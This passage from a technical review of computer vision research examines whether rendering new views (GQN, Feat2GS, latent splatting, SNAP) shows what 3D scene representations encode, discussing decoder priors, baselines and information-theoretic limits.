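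Yet in DeepMind's tests, a tower GQN trained on scenes with one to three objects could render scenes with seven. The different training data may explain much of this disagreement. Encoding the number of objects doesn't help a network render training scenes that all contain two, and 300 scenes is far fewer than DeepMind's 1.8 million training rooms. The simplified GQN in Sitzmann and colleagues' comparison also did poorly when trained on only 1,000 objects. The original GQN's good renderings are therefore evidence about that trained network, but they don't establish that its design will encode counts regardless of its training data.

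### Varying samples and hidden objects

When one object hid most of another, repeated samples from the GQN showed complete objects in different positions and colours. The samples matched when the context views were enough to determine the object's position and colour. Eslami and colleagues interpret the variation between samples as the model's uncertainty about the scene.

This test provides evidence about **recoverability**, because the samples vary in details of the scene that r doesn't determine. Agreement between samples is harder to interpret. If every room in training is square, all samples will show a square room whether or not r contains information about the room's shape.

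Samples for different viewpoints also don't show the same imagined room. *Consistent Generative Query Networks* (Kumar, Eslami and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same laboratory, used a room containing a cube with a handwritten digit on each face. The context views showed at most three faces. When a GQN rendered two views of the same hidden face, it drew a 7 in one and a 0 in the other.

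According to *ROOTS* (2020), a later paper on rendering scenes object by object, this happens because the distribution of z in the original GQN depends on the requested camera pose, so the generator draws a new z for each view. Kumar and colleagues' alternative draws z once per scene, without using the requested camera pose, and then renders every view from it with no further randomness. With 100 possible digits, three independent draws would all be right once in a million attempts, compared with once in a hundred for a single shared draw.

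The inconsistency concerns only what the context views left undetermined, so it doesn't undermine the evidence that r holds what those views showed. But it means that the GQN's renderings of hidden regions can't be treated as views of a single complete 3D scene stored in r.

### A map from a second generator

The maze experiment comes closest to testing a representation with a decoder that wasn't used to train it. Each maze had one or two rooms and several corridors, and the GQN learned to predict views from inside. Eslami and colleagues then trained a separate generator to draw the maze from above, using the same representation, r. The encoder never received an overhead image, and errors in the maps never changed its weights.

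After several observations, the maps closely resembled the real layouts, and the remaining errors were often where a corridor joined a room. The resemblance is good evidence that the layout is **recoverable** from the representation. It also helps test whether the implied geometry is **correct**, because an overhead view shows which rooms connect and where, though it can't reveal errors in height. However, the second generator also learned from a large set of mazes, so it could have completed corridors by following common patterns. A comparison with a map generator trained on another encoder's features would have helped separate the representation's contribution from what the generator had learned about mazes in general.

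The researchers tracked uncertainty with a measure called Bayesian surprise:

surprise = KL(q(z | x, g, r) ‖ π(z | g, r))

Surprise is large when seeing the real view x would greatly change the distribution of z. In one of the object rooms, surprise about a held-out view stayed high after two images and fell after the third, which showed a blue cylinder that also appeared in the held-out view. For the mazes, the researchers calculated the model's predicted surprise in three directions at each of 900 positions. This predicted surprise had almost disappeared after about five observations.

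The fall in predicted surprise shows that the GQN accumulates information across views, since no single image reveals a whole maze. But this measure depends only on the model's own distributions, so a confidently wrong model would also score well. The comparison with the real overhead views is therefore stronger evidence.

### Do views of the same room have similar representations?

Eslami and colleagues tested whether the features are consistent across viewpoints by computing r from single images of many rooms and plotting the results with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat chart. The pool encoder's vectors clustered by room, even when the camera positions were very different. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and redraw single images, instead grouped the images mostly by wall angle.

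The GQN's encoder receives the camera pose as well as the image, while the autoencoder receives only the image. The GQN can use the pose to work out where objects stand in the room, so some of the difference between the two models may come from this extra input rather than from learning to predict new views.

A numerical version of the test gave less favorable results. The researchers compared how much r changed when they moved the camera with how much it changed when they shuffled the objects around the room. For the tower encoder, turning the view by about 40 degrees changed r as much as shuffling all the objects did. The autoencoder gave about the same result. Shuffling consistently had the larger effect for the pool encoder and, less clearly, for the pyramid encoder, but none of the three GQN encoders was fully independent of viewpoint.

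With its default encoder, the GQN rendered accurate pictures from new viewpoints, even though the encoder's features were no more consistent across viewpoints than the autoencoder's. The generator had presumably learned to compensate for this inconsistency.

### Red spheres and arithmetic with scenes

Eslami and colleagues trained another GQN on red objects and on spheres, but never on a red sphere. When shown a red sphere in a test, the network could draw it. This supports the **recoverability** of colour and shape even in combinations that the generator had learned to treat as unlikely. The result wasn't reliable, because 30 to 50 per cent of the samples contained a red cylinder instead. The encoder may have recorded the shape poorly, or the generator may have drawn a familiar object even though the shape was recorded well. The pictures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

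A related test examined whether r represents properties separately. The researchers changed one property at a time, such as an object's colour, and checked whether r moved in a similar direction in different rooms. It did for every object property with the pool and pyramid encoders, though to varying degrees, and for none with the tower encoder. A representation can encode a sphere's colour without giving colour its own direction, so this test concerns how r organises its information, which none of the four claims covers directly.

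If properties do have separate directions, it should be possible to edit a scene by arithmetic:

r(red sphere) − r(blue sphere) + r(blue cylinder) ≈ r(red cylinder)

The generator drew a red cylinder from the combined vector. Similar sums changed the direction of the light, and some worked for objects in different positions. The picture changed as predicted when the researchers altered r itself, so the generator must use those directions when it draws. Because a GQN is trained to draw, this evidence is more direct than it would be for a model trained to do something else.

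The arithmetic also failed for objects of different sizes, and when both the camera positions and the object positions differed. Adding the vectors of two scenes didn't produce one scene with both objects. This may be because the GQN already uses addition to combine several views of the *same* scene. A feature volume can avoid this problem by keeping objects in different cells. When Tung and colleagues added and subtracted objects, their model's pictures matched the intended scenes much better than the tower model's did.

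### Controlling a robot arm

In the last experiment, Eslami and colleagues trained a GQN on images of a coloured target and a simulated robot arm with nine joints. Extra layers compressed the representation, r, to 64 numbers. The researchers then froze the encoder and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) to teach a separate control program to move the arm to the target, using those numbers as input.

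The program reached its final level of performance with about a quarter as many interactions as one that learned from raw pixels. The advantage was greatest when the camera moved during the task. With a fixed camera, some programs trained on pixels performed slightly better in the end, perhaps because the compression had discarded details useful for reaching.

This is evidence that another network can recover information about the arm and target from the GQN's representation and quickly learn to use it. It is weaker evidence that predicting new views was responsible. The GQN had already trained on images from four million scenes, which isn't counted in the saving in interactions, while the pixel-based program started with random weights. An encoder trained on the same images in another way might have provided some of the same advantage. The experiment also shows that the control program uses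 this information, but doesn't test whether the GQN uses it when rendering.

### How much depended on the encoder?

The paper's favourable results come from more than one network. The clusters, the separate directions and the arithmetic come from the pool encoder, while the tower was better at drawing scenes with more objects than it had seen in training.

| Encoder | Size of r | Larger effect on r | Separate directions for properties | Scenes with seven objects |
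|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 65,536 | neither, once the view turns by about 40° | no | accurate |
| Pool | 256 | moving the objects | yes | failed |
| Pyramid | 256 | moving the objects, less clearly | yes | not reported |

Eslami and colleagues attribute the tower encoder's success with seven objects to its spatial grid, and think the pool encoder's vector stores objects in a way that assumes a maximum number. The pool encoder was therefore less flexible, though its representation was tidier. No one could have predicted these differences from the pictures of ordinary test rooms alone.

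The generator also affected the results, with deeper generators predicting the held-out views better. Because the generator and encoder were trained together, a good rendering can't be attributed to the encoder alone. Kaashyap and colleagues' experiment with freer decoders also suggests this.

A rendered view can also look convincing when the underlying geometry is wrong. When shown a wall much taller than any object in its training rooms, the GQN often drew two short walls, one behind the other. From the right angle they lined up and looked like a single tall wall, and the gap was visible only from other camera positions.

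### Beyond synthetic rooms

All of DeepMind's scenes were synthetic, a limit the researchers acknowledged. Axios' *An AI learns to predict a scene from just one image* (2018) quotes Matthias Zwicker of the University of Maryland, who called the network's grasp of scene structure fascinating but thought it unclear how close the approach could come to understanding complex, real environments. Sam Gershman of Harvard objected that the GQN solved only the narrow problem of predicting how a scene looks from another angle.

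Later work has largely resolved the doubt about real images. *SceneTok* (Asim, Wewer and Lenssen, 2026) compresses real video scenes into about 33,000 numbers and renders them with a decoder that, like the GQN's, draws random samples. With 12 context views from RealEstate10K, it scored 23.99 decibels, compared with 21.25 for LVSM, whose representation was almost 50 times larger. The variation between SceneTok's samples also tracks how much information its representation contains. Where the representation lacks information, the decoder can fill in plausible detail.

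Better pictures would do less to answer Gershman's objection. A more accurate rendering of a kitchen would not show whether the same features could help a robot decide which cupboard to open. The robot arm experiment showed that the GQN's representation could help with one other task, but the control program had to learn that task separately.

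## Can the test be applied to a model that was never trained to render?

DeepMind trained the GQN to draw new views, so it already has a decoder for the test. Most vision models learn other tasks, such as matching photographs to captions or outlining objects, and have no decoder that could draw a scene from a new position. Researchers can still test such a model by freezing its features and adding the missing parts. But the added parts can also supply information about the scene, in which case the test measures the model and the added parts together.

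Chen and colleagues applied this approach to ten models with Feat2GS, the test mentioned earlier that fits a small readout to each scene.

### From frozen features to a scene

The test begins with two to seven photographs of a scene. Each model converts them into feature maps, and principal component analysis reduces every map to 256 channels so that a model with 1,280 channels has no advantage over one with 512. This step keeps the directions in which the features vary most, so it could discard geometric information that varies only a little. But 256 channels are probably more than enough. *GAE* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that features from Depth Anything 3 with 3,072 channels had only about 11 effective dimensions.

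Next, the program enlarges each map until every pixel has its own feature vector. The readout has two layers of 256 units each and turns every vector into a blob. Each blob's colour takes 48 numbers because it can change with the viewing direction. The program then fits the readout to the context views and scores it on the held-out views, as described earlier.

The Feat2GS readout receives only the features at a pixel, not the pixel's coordinates. If a room contained two identical chairs and a model gave both the same features, the readout would have to put both chairs in the same place. To score well, a model needs features that differ between places but stay similar across photographs of the same place. The features don't need to contain distances, because if they identify a patch as the seat of the left chair, the readout can learn during fitting where that seat is in the room. Feat2GS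 is therefore closer to a test of consistency across viewpoints than to a depth probe.

Chen and colleagues run the test in three modes. In Geometry mode, the readout supplies the blobs' positions, shapes and opacities, while the program adjusts each blob's colour directly, without using the features. In Texture mode, the readout supplies the colours and the program adjusts the other properties directly. In All mode, the readout supplies everything. The table gives the average PSNR over six datasets of rooms, objects and outdoor scenes. The baseline is the control test that replaces the features with each pixel's coordinates, colour and image number.

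| Mode | Read from the features | Adjusted directly | Ten models (dB) | Baseline (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | position, shape, opacity | colour | 19.44 to 19.73 | 15.01 |
| Texture | colour | position, shape, opacity | 17.81 to 18.13 | 18.80 |
| All | everything | nothing | 19.32 to 19.66 | 15.02 |

### One decibel in the picture, twice the error in shape

On a seventh dataset, DTU, Chen and colleagues could also compare the blobs' positions with scanned surfaces. The last column gives the average distance between matched points, so lower is better.

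| Features | What the model learned to do | PSNR (dB) | Point distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIO | imitate DINOv2, CLIP and SAM | 21.78 | 5.4 |
| MASt3R | estimate and match 3D points in image pairs | 21.44 | 6.6 |
| DINO | describe images, without labels | 21.40 | 6.9 |
| DUSt3R | estimate 3D points from image pairs | 21.36 | 7.0 |
| CLIP | match images to captions | 21.26 | 6.7 |
| MiDaS | estimate depth from one image | 21.09 | 8.2 |
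| DINOv2 | describe images, without labels | 21.01 | 8.6 |
| MAE | fill in hidden parts of images | 20.96 | 8.4 |
| SAM | outline objects | 20.93 | 8.8 |
| Stable Diffusion | generate images from text | 20.76 | 11.6 |
| Baseline | (no model) | 16.09 | 46.7 |

The squared errors of all ten models lie within about one decibel of each other, so the worst is about 26 per cent higher than the best. Over the same range the point distance more than doubles, which shows that a slightly worse picture can go with a much less accurate shape.

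The two rankings are very similar. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between PSNR and point distance (ignoring the sign), along with 0.95 for accuracy and 0.80 for completeness. Accuracy is the distance from each reconstructed point to the nearest scanned one, and completeness is the distance in the other direction. The baseline could have inflated all three correlations because it is far behind every model on every measure, and one outlier can produce a high correlation even if the measures are unrelated across the other entries.

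Recalculating from the published scores shows that this isn't what happened. The reported figures match rank correlations:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of entries, and d is the difference between an entry's PSNR rank and its distance rank. Five models' ranks differ by one or two places, so the squared differences add up to 8. This gives a ρ of 0.96 with the baseline (n = 11) and 0.95 without it (n = 10).

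An ordinary correlation, which also takes the size of the gaps into account, falls from 0.997 to 0.92 without the baseline. Leaving out RADIO and Stable Diffusion, the best and worst models, as well gives 0.96. Completeness has a weaker rank correlation with PSNR, which drops from 0.80 to 0.73 without the baseline, partly because CLIP comes first for completeness but only fifth for PSNR, while RADIO does the reverse.

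So on DTU, the pictures are a good guide to which models' blobs lie closest to the real surfaces. This is less clear for the other six datasets, where the averages in Geometry mode span only 0.29 decibels. The correlation was also measured on the finished blobs, whose positions don't come from the features alone.

### Why raw colours win in Texture mode

The baseline scores more than four decibels below every model in Geometry mode, but in Texture mode it beats all ten. Its input includes each pixel's colour, so the readout only has to pass that colour on. With the models, the readout depends on their features having retained the colour, which much of their training discouraged. DINO, for example, learned to give similar outputs for a photograph before and after changes to its colours and sharpness. DUSt3R learned to ignore differences in appearance between photographs of the same place,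 and matching images to captions rarely required CLIP to record exact shades.

The features are also coarse. Most of these models compute one vector for each patch of 14 or 16 pixels a side, and enlarging the feature map can't recover the colours of single pixels.

The baseline is therefore a useful minimum in Geometry mode, but in Texture mode it starts with most of the answer. A model that scores below it there may still encode plenty of colour information in its features. The baseline's lead also depends on the metric. Its average LPIPS is 0.335, slightly worse than every model's (0.328 to 0.332). Models whose training included filling in hidden parts of images, such as MAE and MASt3R, did best on LPIPS.

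Colour also affects All mode, where LPIPS is about 0.05 worse than in Geometry mode and the pictures look blurred. RADIO, which performs best in Geometry mode, does noticeably worse in All mode. When Chen and colleagues combined its features with MAE's and the baseline's raw colours, the result beat the best single model in All mode. The blur therefore mostly reflects missing colour information, so Geometry mode better measures 3D structure.

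### Information that bypasses the features

Much of what appears in a Feat2GS picture does not come from the tested features. The largest outside contribution is probably the initial point cloud, which DUSt3R supplies. Before the program compares any rendering with a photograph, the readout learns to reproduce DUSt3R's points from the tested model's features, so it begins by learning another model's geometry. Chen and colleagues added this warm start because a readout working from a few photographs easily gets stuck in a poor solution. DUSt3R is also one of the ten models under test, and its points are presumably easy to predict from its own features.

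DUSt3R also estimates the camera poses for both the context and held-out views. Chen and colleagues wanted to use casual photographs, which cover more kinds of scene than datasets with measured geometry but come without known poses. The program refines the context poses while it fits the readout. Before scoring, it also adjusts each held-out camera's pose until the rendered image matches the real photograph as closely as possible.

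This last step is useful because an error of a few centimetres in the camera's position would spoil the score of a perfect scene. But it uses the held-out view, and it can hide a small displacement of the whole scene. The program also masks pixels in both the drawing and the photograph if no context view covers them or their depth disagrees with DUSt3R's estimate. Masked pixels add no error, so they raise every model's PSNR by about the same amount and should hardly affect the ranking.

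In Geometry mode, every blob has its own 48 freely adjusted colour numbers, and in Texture mode, its own freely adjusted position, shape and opacity. This keeps poor colour information from spoiling a test of geometry, and poor geometric information from spoiling a test of texture. The free values are fitted only to the context views, so they can't be copied from a held-out view. But they can make wrong geometry harder to correct. A blob at the wrong distance can show a different colour to each context camera, which reduces the mismatch with the photographs that would otherwise lead the readout to move it.

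The readout's weights can also store facts about the scene, so Chen and colleagues kept the readout small to make it "an information conduit rather than a memory storage". Kaashyap and colleagues found that a freer decoder takes over work from the encoder, which supports this choice, although they trained the two together. The readout has on the order of 100,000 weights, fewer than the blobs from one photograph 512 pixels wide, so it can't simply list every position.

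The baseline offers some evidence that memorising isn't enough. Coordinates and an image number identify every pixel, so a readout that could memorise the scene could do so from these inputs, yet the baseline reaches only 15 decibels. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the baseline's readout gets six numbers per pixel instead of 256, and it is hard to train small networks to learn detailed functions of a few raw numbers. Features from the same ten networks with random weights would be a better control.

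Training one readout on many scenes and keeping it fixed for new ones would prevent it from memorising the new scenes, but it would introduce a decoder prior, meaning the readout could fill in details that the representation doesn't contain.

InstantSplat, an existing method that also starts from DUSt3R's points and cameras but adjusts every property of the blobs directly, provides a rough baseline without features from the tested models. It scored 18.87 decibels on the same six datasets, and the ten models' features improved on that by only 0.6 to 0.9 decibels in Geometry mode. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting in InstantSplat. With so few photographs, its freely adjusted blobs fit fine details of the context views too closely, and objects break apart when the camera moves. The features appear to help mainly by keeping the blobs in order between the photographs,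 although most of the layout was already available from DUSt3R.

### What the ranking still shows

All ten models receive the same help, so the differences between them must come from their features, or from how well those features suit a small readout. The result for RADIO is the most convincing because its features beat DUSt3R's, although RADIO learned only from two-dimensional images and the warm start used DUSt3R's points. RADIO is also the largest of the networks with a standard transformer design, but size is probably not the main reason for its lead. Chen and colleagues joined the features of DINOv2, CLIP and SAM, the three models RADIO was trained to imitate, and reduced them to the usual 256 channels. The result was at least as good as RADIO's.

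Stable Diffusion's last place is also credible because El Banani and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by matching patches between photographs, without rendering anything.

The comparison between DUSt3R and MiDaS is less reliable. The two share an encoder design and trained on similar amounts of data, but DUSt3R learned to predict points in a shared coordinate frame and MiDaS learned to predict depth. A chair's depth changes as the camera approaches, while its position in a shared frame stays the same. Chen and colleagues suggest this is why DUSt3R's features are more consistent across views and score higher. Their explanation makes sense, but the warm start also favours DUSt3R in this comparison. Repeating the test with starting points from an unrelated method would help show whether they are right.

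The order in the middle of the table deserves little weight. Over the six datasets, MASt3R averages 19.67 decibels in Geometry mode and DUSt3R averages 19.66. The order also changes with the scenes. RADIO ranks first on Tanks and Temples, which has large, complex scenes, but eighth on LLFF, where the camera moves little.

### Autoencoder latents that disagree between views

The Stable Diffusion features in Feat2GS come from the network that removes noise during image generation. Stable Diffusion also contains an autoencoder, which researchers can test with its existing decoder. The encoder shrinks an image to an eighth of its width and height and stores four numbers, called a latent, at each position. This leaves 1/48 as many numbers as in the original image, and the decoder turns them back into a picture. Autoencoders of this kind preserve an image's appearance, as Lu and colleagues note,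 so the picture looks right as long as the camera doesn't move.

To move the camera, researchers encode each context view and fit blobs that carry latents instead of colours. They splat the blobs from a new position and pass the result to the unchanged decoder. This requires the latents to agree between views. Schnepf, Kassab and colleagues (2024), in *Bringing NeRFs to the Latent Space*, define a set of images as 3D-consistent if a single 3D model M can produce all of them:

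Render(M, p) = x_p for every camera pose p

where x_p is the image from pose p. Photographs of a still scene meet this condition by nature. Their latents generally don't, because the autoencoder learned from single images and had no reason to give a table edge the same numbers from two directions.

Suppose one of the four numbers is +1 at the table edge in one view and −1 in another. If a blob stores a single value a for that number, its squared error is (a − 1)² + (a + 1)², which is smallest when a is 0, so the fitted scene loses whatever that number encoded. A number that is 0.5 in both views stays at 0.5.

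Hirschorn, Sela and colleagues (2025), in *Splatent*, found that this happens mainly to fine detail. They compared the spatial frequencies in more than 45,000 latents from 140 scenes with those in the splatted versions. The coarse patterns survived, but the fine ones mostly averaged out, and the decoded pictures were blurred. The supplement reports the same result for the autoencoders of SDXL and FLUX, two other image generators. *ReconSplat* (2026), a different method that builds on Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, also lists the lack of agreement between views as a limitation.

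Hirschorn and colleagues leave the autoencoder as it is and repair the splatted latents before decoding them. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, receives the splatted latent together with the latents of nearby context views, called reference views. They tested this on DL3DV with 30 context views per scene:

| Repair before decoding | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16.37 | 0.704 |
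| diffusion model, no reference views | 19.47 | 0.389 |
| diffusion model, one reference view | 21.61 | 0.276 |
| diffusion model, three reference views | 21.94 | 0.265 |

The repair adds more than five decibels without changing the blobs. About three come from the diffusion model alone, which Hirschorn and colleagues had tuned on 400 other scenes from the same dataset, and the rest come from detail in the reference views. The repaired pictures also agree better with one another. Their score on MEt3R, which measures inconsistency between views, is 0.077, compared with 0.111 before the repair. Someone who saw only these pictures might conclude that the autoencoder's latents were consistent, but the repair was needed because the latents were inconsistent.

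The blurred latents still contribute important information. The supplement to *Splatent* compares the method with SEVA, a diffusion model that works from reference views without a fitted 3D scene, on a different dataset, Mip-NeRF 360. Splatent and SEVA had similar LPIPS scores (0.364 and 0.360), but Splatent reached a PSNR of 20.42 decibels and SEVA only 17.36. Both produced convincing detail, but SEVA's matched the real scene less closely. The two systems use different diffusion models, which could account for part of the gap, but the result fits the finding that splatted latents keep the coarse layout.

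### The same latents with another renderer

A low score from this test can also reflect the splatting method. In *Latent Radiance Fields with 3D-aware 2D Representations*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) splatted the same unmodified latents in two ways on DL3DV. Feature-3DGS, which produced the unrepaired score of 16.37 above, scored 16.60 decibels, and their own version scored 20.57. Feature-3DGS gives each blob one latent for all directions, whereas theirs lets the latent change with the viewing direction. This probably explains much of the four-decibel difference, since a blob whose latent varies can absorb some of the disagreement between views without the original latents agreeing any better.

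Zhou and colleagues then tried to make the latents themselves agree. They found matching points in photographs of 784 scenes and retrained the encoder with a penalty on the difference between the latents at those points. They also retrained the decoder on splatted latents:

| Retrained part | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| none | 20.57 |
| encoder | 21.16 |
| decoder | 21.73 |
| both | 22.45 |

Retraining the encoder was the only change that made the latents more consistent, but it helped about half as much as training the decoder to handle imperfect latents. Both changes improve the pictures, but a test of what the latents contain should keep the decoder fixed, because otherwise it can learn to compensate for their faults.

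Lu and colleagues compress the features of Depth Anything 3 into a small latent. They train a new decoder for colour but freeze the original network that predicts depth and 3D points, so it can't adapt to information lost in compression. This is a stricter test of geometry than a retrained image decoder, but it only works for a model that already outputs depth.

Compression itself doesn't seem to make latents inconsistent between views. In *Exploring 3D-aware Latent Spaces for Efficiently Learning Numerous Scenes* (2024), Schnepf's group retrained Stable Diffusion's autoencoder together with 3D scenes of 500 computer-generated cars. They then fitted new cars in the retrained latent space and tuned the decoder further, reaching 28.48 decibels on held-out views, compared with 28.40 for scenes fitted directly to the colour images. Single cars are much simpler than furnished rooms, and tuning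 the decoder again contributed to the score. But the latents were as small as before, so the disagreement between views probably comes from training on single images.

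## How much of the picture comes from the decoder?

Retraining a decoder can improve the pictures without changing the representation, as it did with Stable Diffusion's latents. But any trained decoder can add only a limited amount of information about a particular scene.

### What a decoder can get right by guessing

Suppose researchers train a decoder on many scenes, freeze it and use it to draw a new room. Whatever distinguishes this room from others has to reach the picture through the representation, because the decoder's weights are the same for every room. Information theory calls this limit the data-processing inequality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply it to language models in this form:

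I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

T is the property of interest, R is the representation and c is any function of R. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A frozen decoder is a function of R, so its picture can't carry more information about the room than the features do. Random numbers like those in the Generative Query Network's generator don't change this, provided they don't depend on the room. The requested camera pose can leak a little information, because a pose taken from a real camera can't be inside a wall. The limit also doesn't apply to readouts fitted to each scene, because their weights take in information directly from the context views.

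A picture can still be right without carrying any information. If 90 per cent of chairs have four legs and the rest have three, a decoder that always draws four legs is right nine times out of ten without using the features. The most that features could add about the number of legs is

H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Wall colour is harder to guess. With eight equally likely colours, a guess is right 12.5 per cent of the time, and a decoder that is always right needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits from the features. For scores in between, Fano's inequality gives the least information that could produce a given error rate:

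| Property | Right by guessing | Right in the test | Least information in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Number of legs | 90% | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| Wall colour | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 bits |
| Wall colour | 12.5% | 90% | 2.25 bits |
| Wall colour | 12.5% | 100% | 3 bits |

A score of 90 per cent is therefore no evidence about the features in one case and good evidence in the other. The figure of 0.47 bits is an average over very different cases. Learning that a chair has four legs provides only 0.15 bits, while learning that it has three provides 3.3. A test set of ordinary rooms consists mostly of cases that the decoder would get right anyway, so atypical scenes are much more informative.

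Re-rendering is better at showing that features encode something than at showing that they don't. If the decoder correctly renders a three-legged chair, that is strong evidence that the features encode the missing leg. If it renders four legs, that is weaker evidence that they don't, because the decoder may produce a typical chair even when the features specify an unusual one.

The same inequality limits the encoder, since features can't contain more information about a room than the context views and any camera poses the encoder receives. Pimentel and colleagues make this point about the language model BERT, whose features contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. If information were all that mattered, the original photographs would always be at least as good as any encoder's features. But researchers usually also want to know how easily a decoder can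 extract the information, so the decoder's power matters.

### A freer decoder and a less useful encoder

Kaashyap and colleagues varied how much freedom the decoder has in SNAP, a model whose encoder and decoder are trained together. SNAP starts from the patch features of DINOv3, a frozen image model. Its encoder combines the patches of up to six context views without their camera poses, which only the decoder receives. The decoder then predicts the held-out view's DINOv3 features, rather than its colours, at each position of a 16-by-16 grid.

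Each position first collects information from the scene tokens, with PRoPE supplying the camera geometry. In most view synthesis transformers, the positions then exchange information with one another. Kaashyap and colleagues restricted this exchange to square blocks and trained versions with blocks of 1×1, 2×2, 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16 patches. Each patch is rendered from the scene tokens alone when the blocks are 1×1, whereas 16×16 blocks let each position use the whole emerging picture, as in LVSM and LagerNVS.

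On RealEstate10K, wider blocks made the predicted features more accurate. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained small networks on its features for three tasks. But the wider the blocks, the worse these networks were at matching points between two views, locating a new photograph relative to known ones, and estimating the camera poses of a set of photographs.

The likely reason is that neighbouring patches help predict each other. If a decoder has half of a table edge, it can continue the line without using the scene tokens to locate the other half. Training then puts little pressure on the encoder to record exactly where the edge runs.

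The sweep is good evidence for this explanation because only the block size changed. The published plots show standardised scores, though, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. SNAP also trains a new encoder for every block size. In a test on frozen features, a freer decoder couldn't make the encoder worse, but it could still complete table edges, making the features look better than they are. Measuring that effect would require a similar sweep with one fixed encoder.

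### Comparing SNAP with other encoders

Kaashyap and colleagues also compared the finished model, which uses 1×1 blocks, with other encoders. The first two columns give the percentage of points matched to within 10 pixels. The other two give a score from 0 to 100 that combines accuracy in camera rotation and position. Every column except the second is for RealEstate10K.

| Encoder | Points matched | Points matched, DL3DV | Locating a photograph | Estimating poses |
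|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVSM | 14.8 | 11.1 | 29.4 | 47.0 |
| RayZer | 13.5 | 13.5 | 20.1 | 59.6 |
| LagerNVS | 27.4 | 11.3 | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| VGGT | 32.8 | 13.7 | 34.7 | 68.7 |
| SNAP | 36.3 | 13.3 | 34.7 | 62.3 |

SNAP does better than the three models that learned to render pixels in nearly every column, and about as well as VGGT, which learned from measured 3D data. LagerNVS's encoder started from VGGT's weights, but after training to render with a powerful decoder, it scored lower than VGGT in all four columns. That would be expected if such training makes an encoder lose geometric information, but the table alone doesn't show that the decoder was responsible.

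SNAP also works from smaller images than VGGT (256 pixels wide rather than 518), which makes its results more impressive. LVSM and RayZer don't arrange their scene tokens in a grid, so the researchers added an attention step that maps the tokens onto one. Information lost in that step may partly explain the two models' low scores.

The frozen DINOv3 features are probably a more serious confound, because SNAP starts from features that already contain a lot of information about images. In the same paper, the researchers also matched points by comparing features directly, with no trained network. They placed 45.8 per cent of points correctly on RealEstate10K using DINOv3 features and 78.2 per cent using SNAP features. When they used MAE instead of DINOv3, the figure rose from 17.7 per cent with the original features to 75.3 per cent with SNAP. Training on view synthesis clearly added something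 that the original features lacked.

The results for depth are different. On Hypersim, a set of synthetic indoor scenes, depth predicted from SNAP's features was within about 25 per cent of the true value for 64.7 per cent of pixels, compared with 38.5 per cent for LVSM's. DINOv3 alone reached 61.9 per cent, so most of SNAP's lead over LVSM on this task seems to come from its input features rather than its restricted decoder.

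SNAP's features also helped a simulated robot arm keep working when its camera was moved. Control programs that used DINOv3 failed quickly once the camera had shifted by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), while those that used SNAP were nearly as robust as those that used VGGT. This supports the point-matching results, because the arm's task and images were new to SNAP.

### What the decoder has to predict

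SNAP differs from LVSM in its prediction target as well as its decoder. Kaashyap and colleagues tested the target separately by training models to predict either colours or features from different layers of the 12-layer DINOv3. Features from early layers stay close to the original colours and textures, while those from later layers represent objects and their parts.

The most accurate reconstruction came from a model that predicted layer 2 from layer 9, but its encoder wasn't the best at matching points. Matching generally improved when the target was a middle or late layer, and it was consistently worse when the target was colours or an early layer. The researchers' explanation is that much of the variation in colours comes from lighting and fine texture, so an encoder trained to reproduce them uses capacity on details that contain little information about shape.

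Part of this result is unsurprising, because reconstruction scores for different targets aren't really comparable, and layer 2 may simply be easier to predict. The matching scores are comparable because they measure the same task for every model.

The choice of geometric test also affects which encoder looks best, although colours are a poor target in all the tests. Taking layer 4 as input gave about 6 per cent better matching than layer 11, but the resulting features were less consistent when the researchers matched points from one view to another and back again. They chose layer 11 for both input and target.

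These results matter less for tests on frozen features, where predicting colours can't alter what the encoder has learned.

### Where no context view looked

The decoder contributes most to parts of the scene that no context view shows. The two main types of decoder handle these parts differently. A deterministic decoder always produces the same picture from the same features, while a generative one draws random samples.

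*Resolving Representation Ambiguity in Feedforward Novel View Synthesis Transformer via Semantic-Spatial Decoupling* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied deterministic models based on LVSM. The models often blurred details in regions that the context views showed with little overlap, and could produce "gray or meaningless pixels" in regions that no context view showed. On RealEstate10K, LVSM's PSNR fell from 24.5 decibels with two context views 30 degrees apart to 16.2 at 90 degrees and 13.3 at 180 degrees. The paper's improved model, which processes colours and camera rays in separate channels, reached only 13.6 decibels at 180 degrees.

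Drawing grey makes sense when the loss is based on squared error. Suppose a hidden wall is black (0) in half of all matching rooms and white (1) in the other half. A decoder that draws mid-grey always has a squared error of 0.25, which is a PSNR of 6 decibels. A generative decoder that picks black or white at random is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5, or 3 decibels. More generally, a random draw from the correct distribution has twice the expected squared error of the average picture. A decoder that invents a plausible wall therefore gets a lower PSNR than one that draws grey, even though people would probably prefer the invented wall.

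Wu and colleagues report a comparison that fits this pattern. GEN3C, a large generative model, has a published PSNR of 24.08 decibels on RealEstate10K, lower than the 27.21 of their own deterministic model. GEN3C does slightly better on LPIPS, which is closer to human judgment (0.110 compared with 0.125, where lower is better). The two models' scores come from different test protocols, so the comparison is only rough.

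For a re-rendering test, grey patches are more useful than convincing invented detail because they show where the decoder lacked information. But they only reveal uncertainty about things that varied in training. If nearly every hidden corner in the training rooms was a plain white wall, the average picture is also a plain white wall, and a deterministic decoder will draw it sharply. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by scoring regions visible in at least one context view separately from regions visible in none. A good score on the unseen regions reflects the decoder's prior more than the features, except where the visible parts of the room give clues to the hidden ones.

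### Drawing many pictures from the same features

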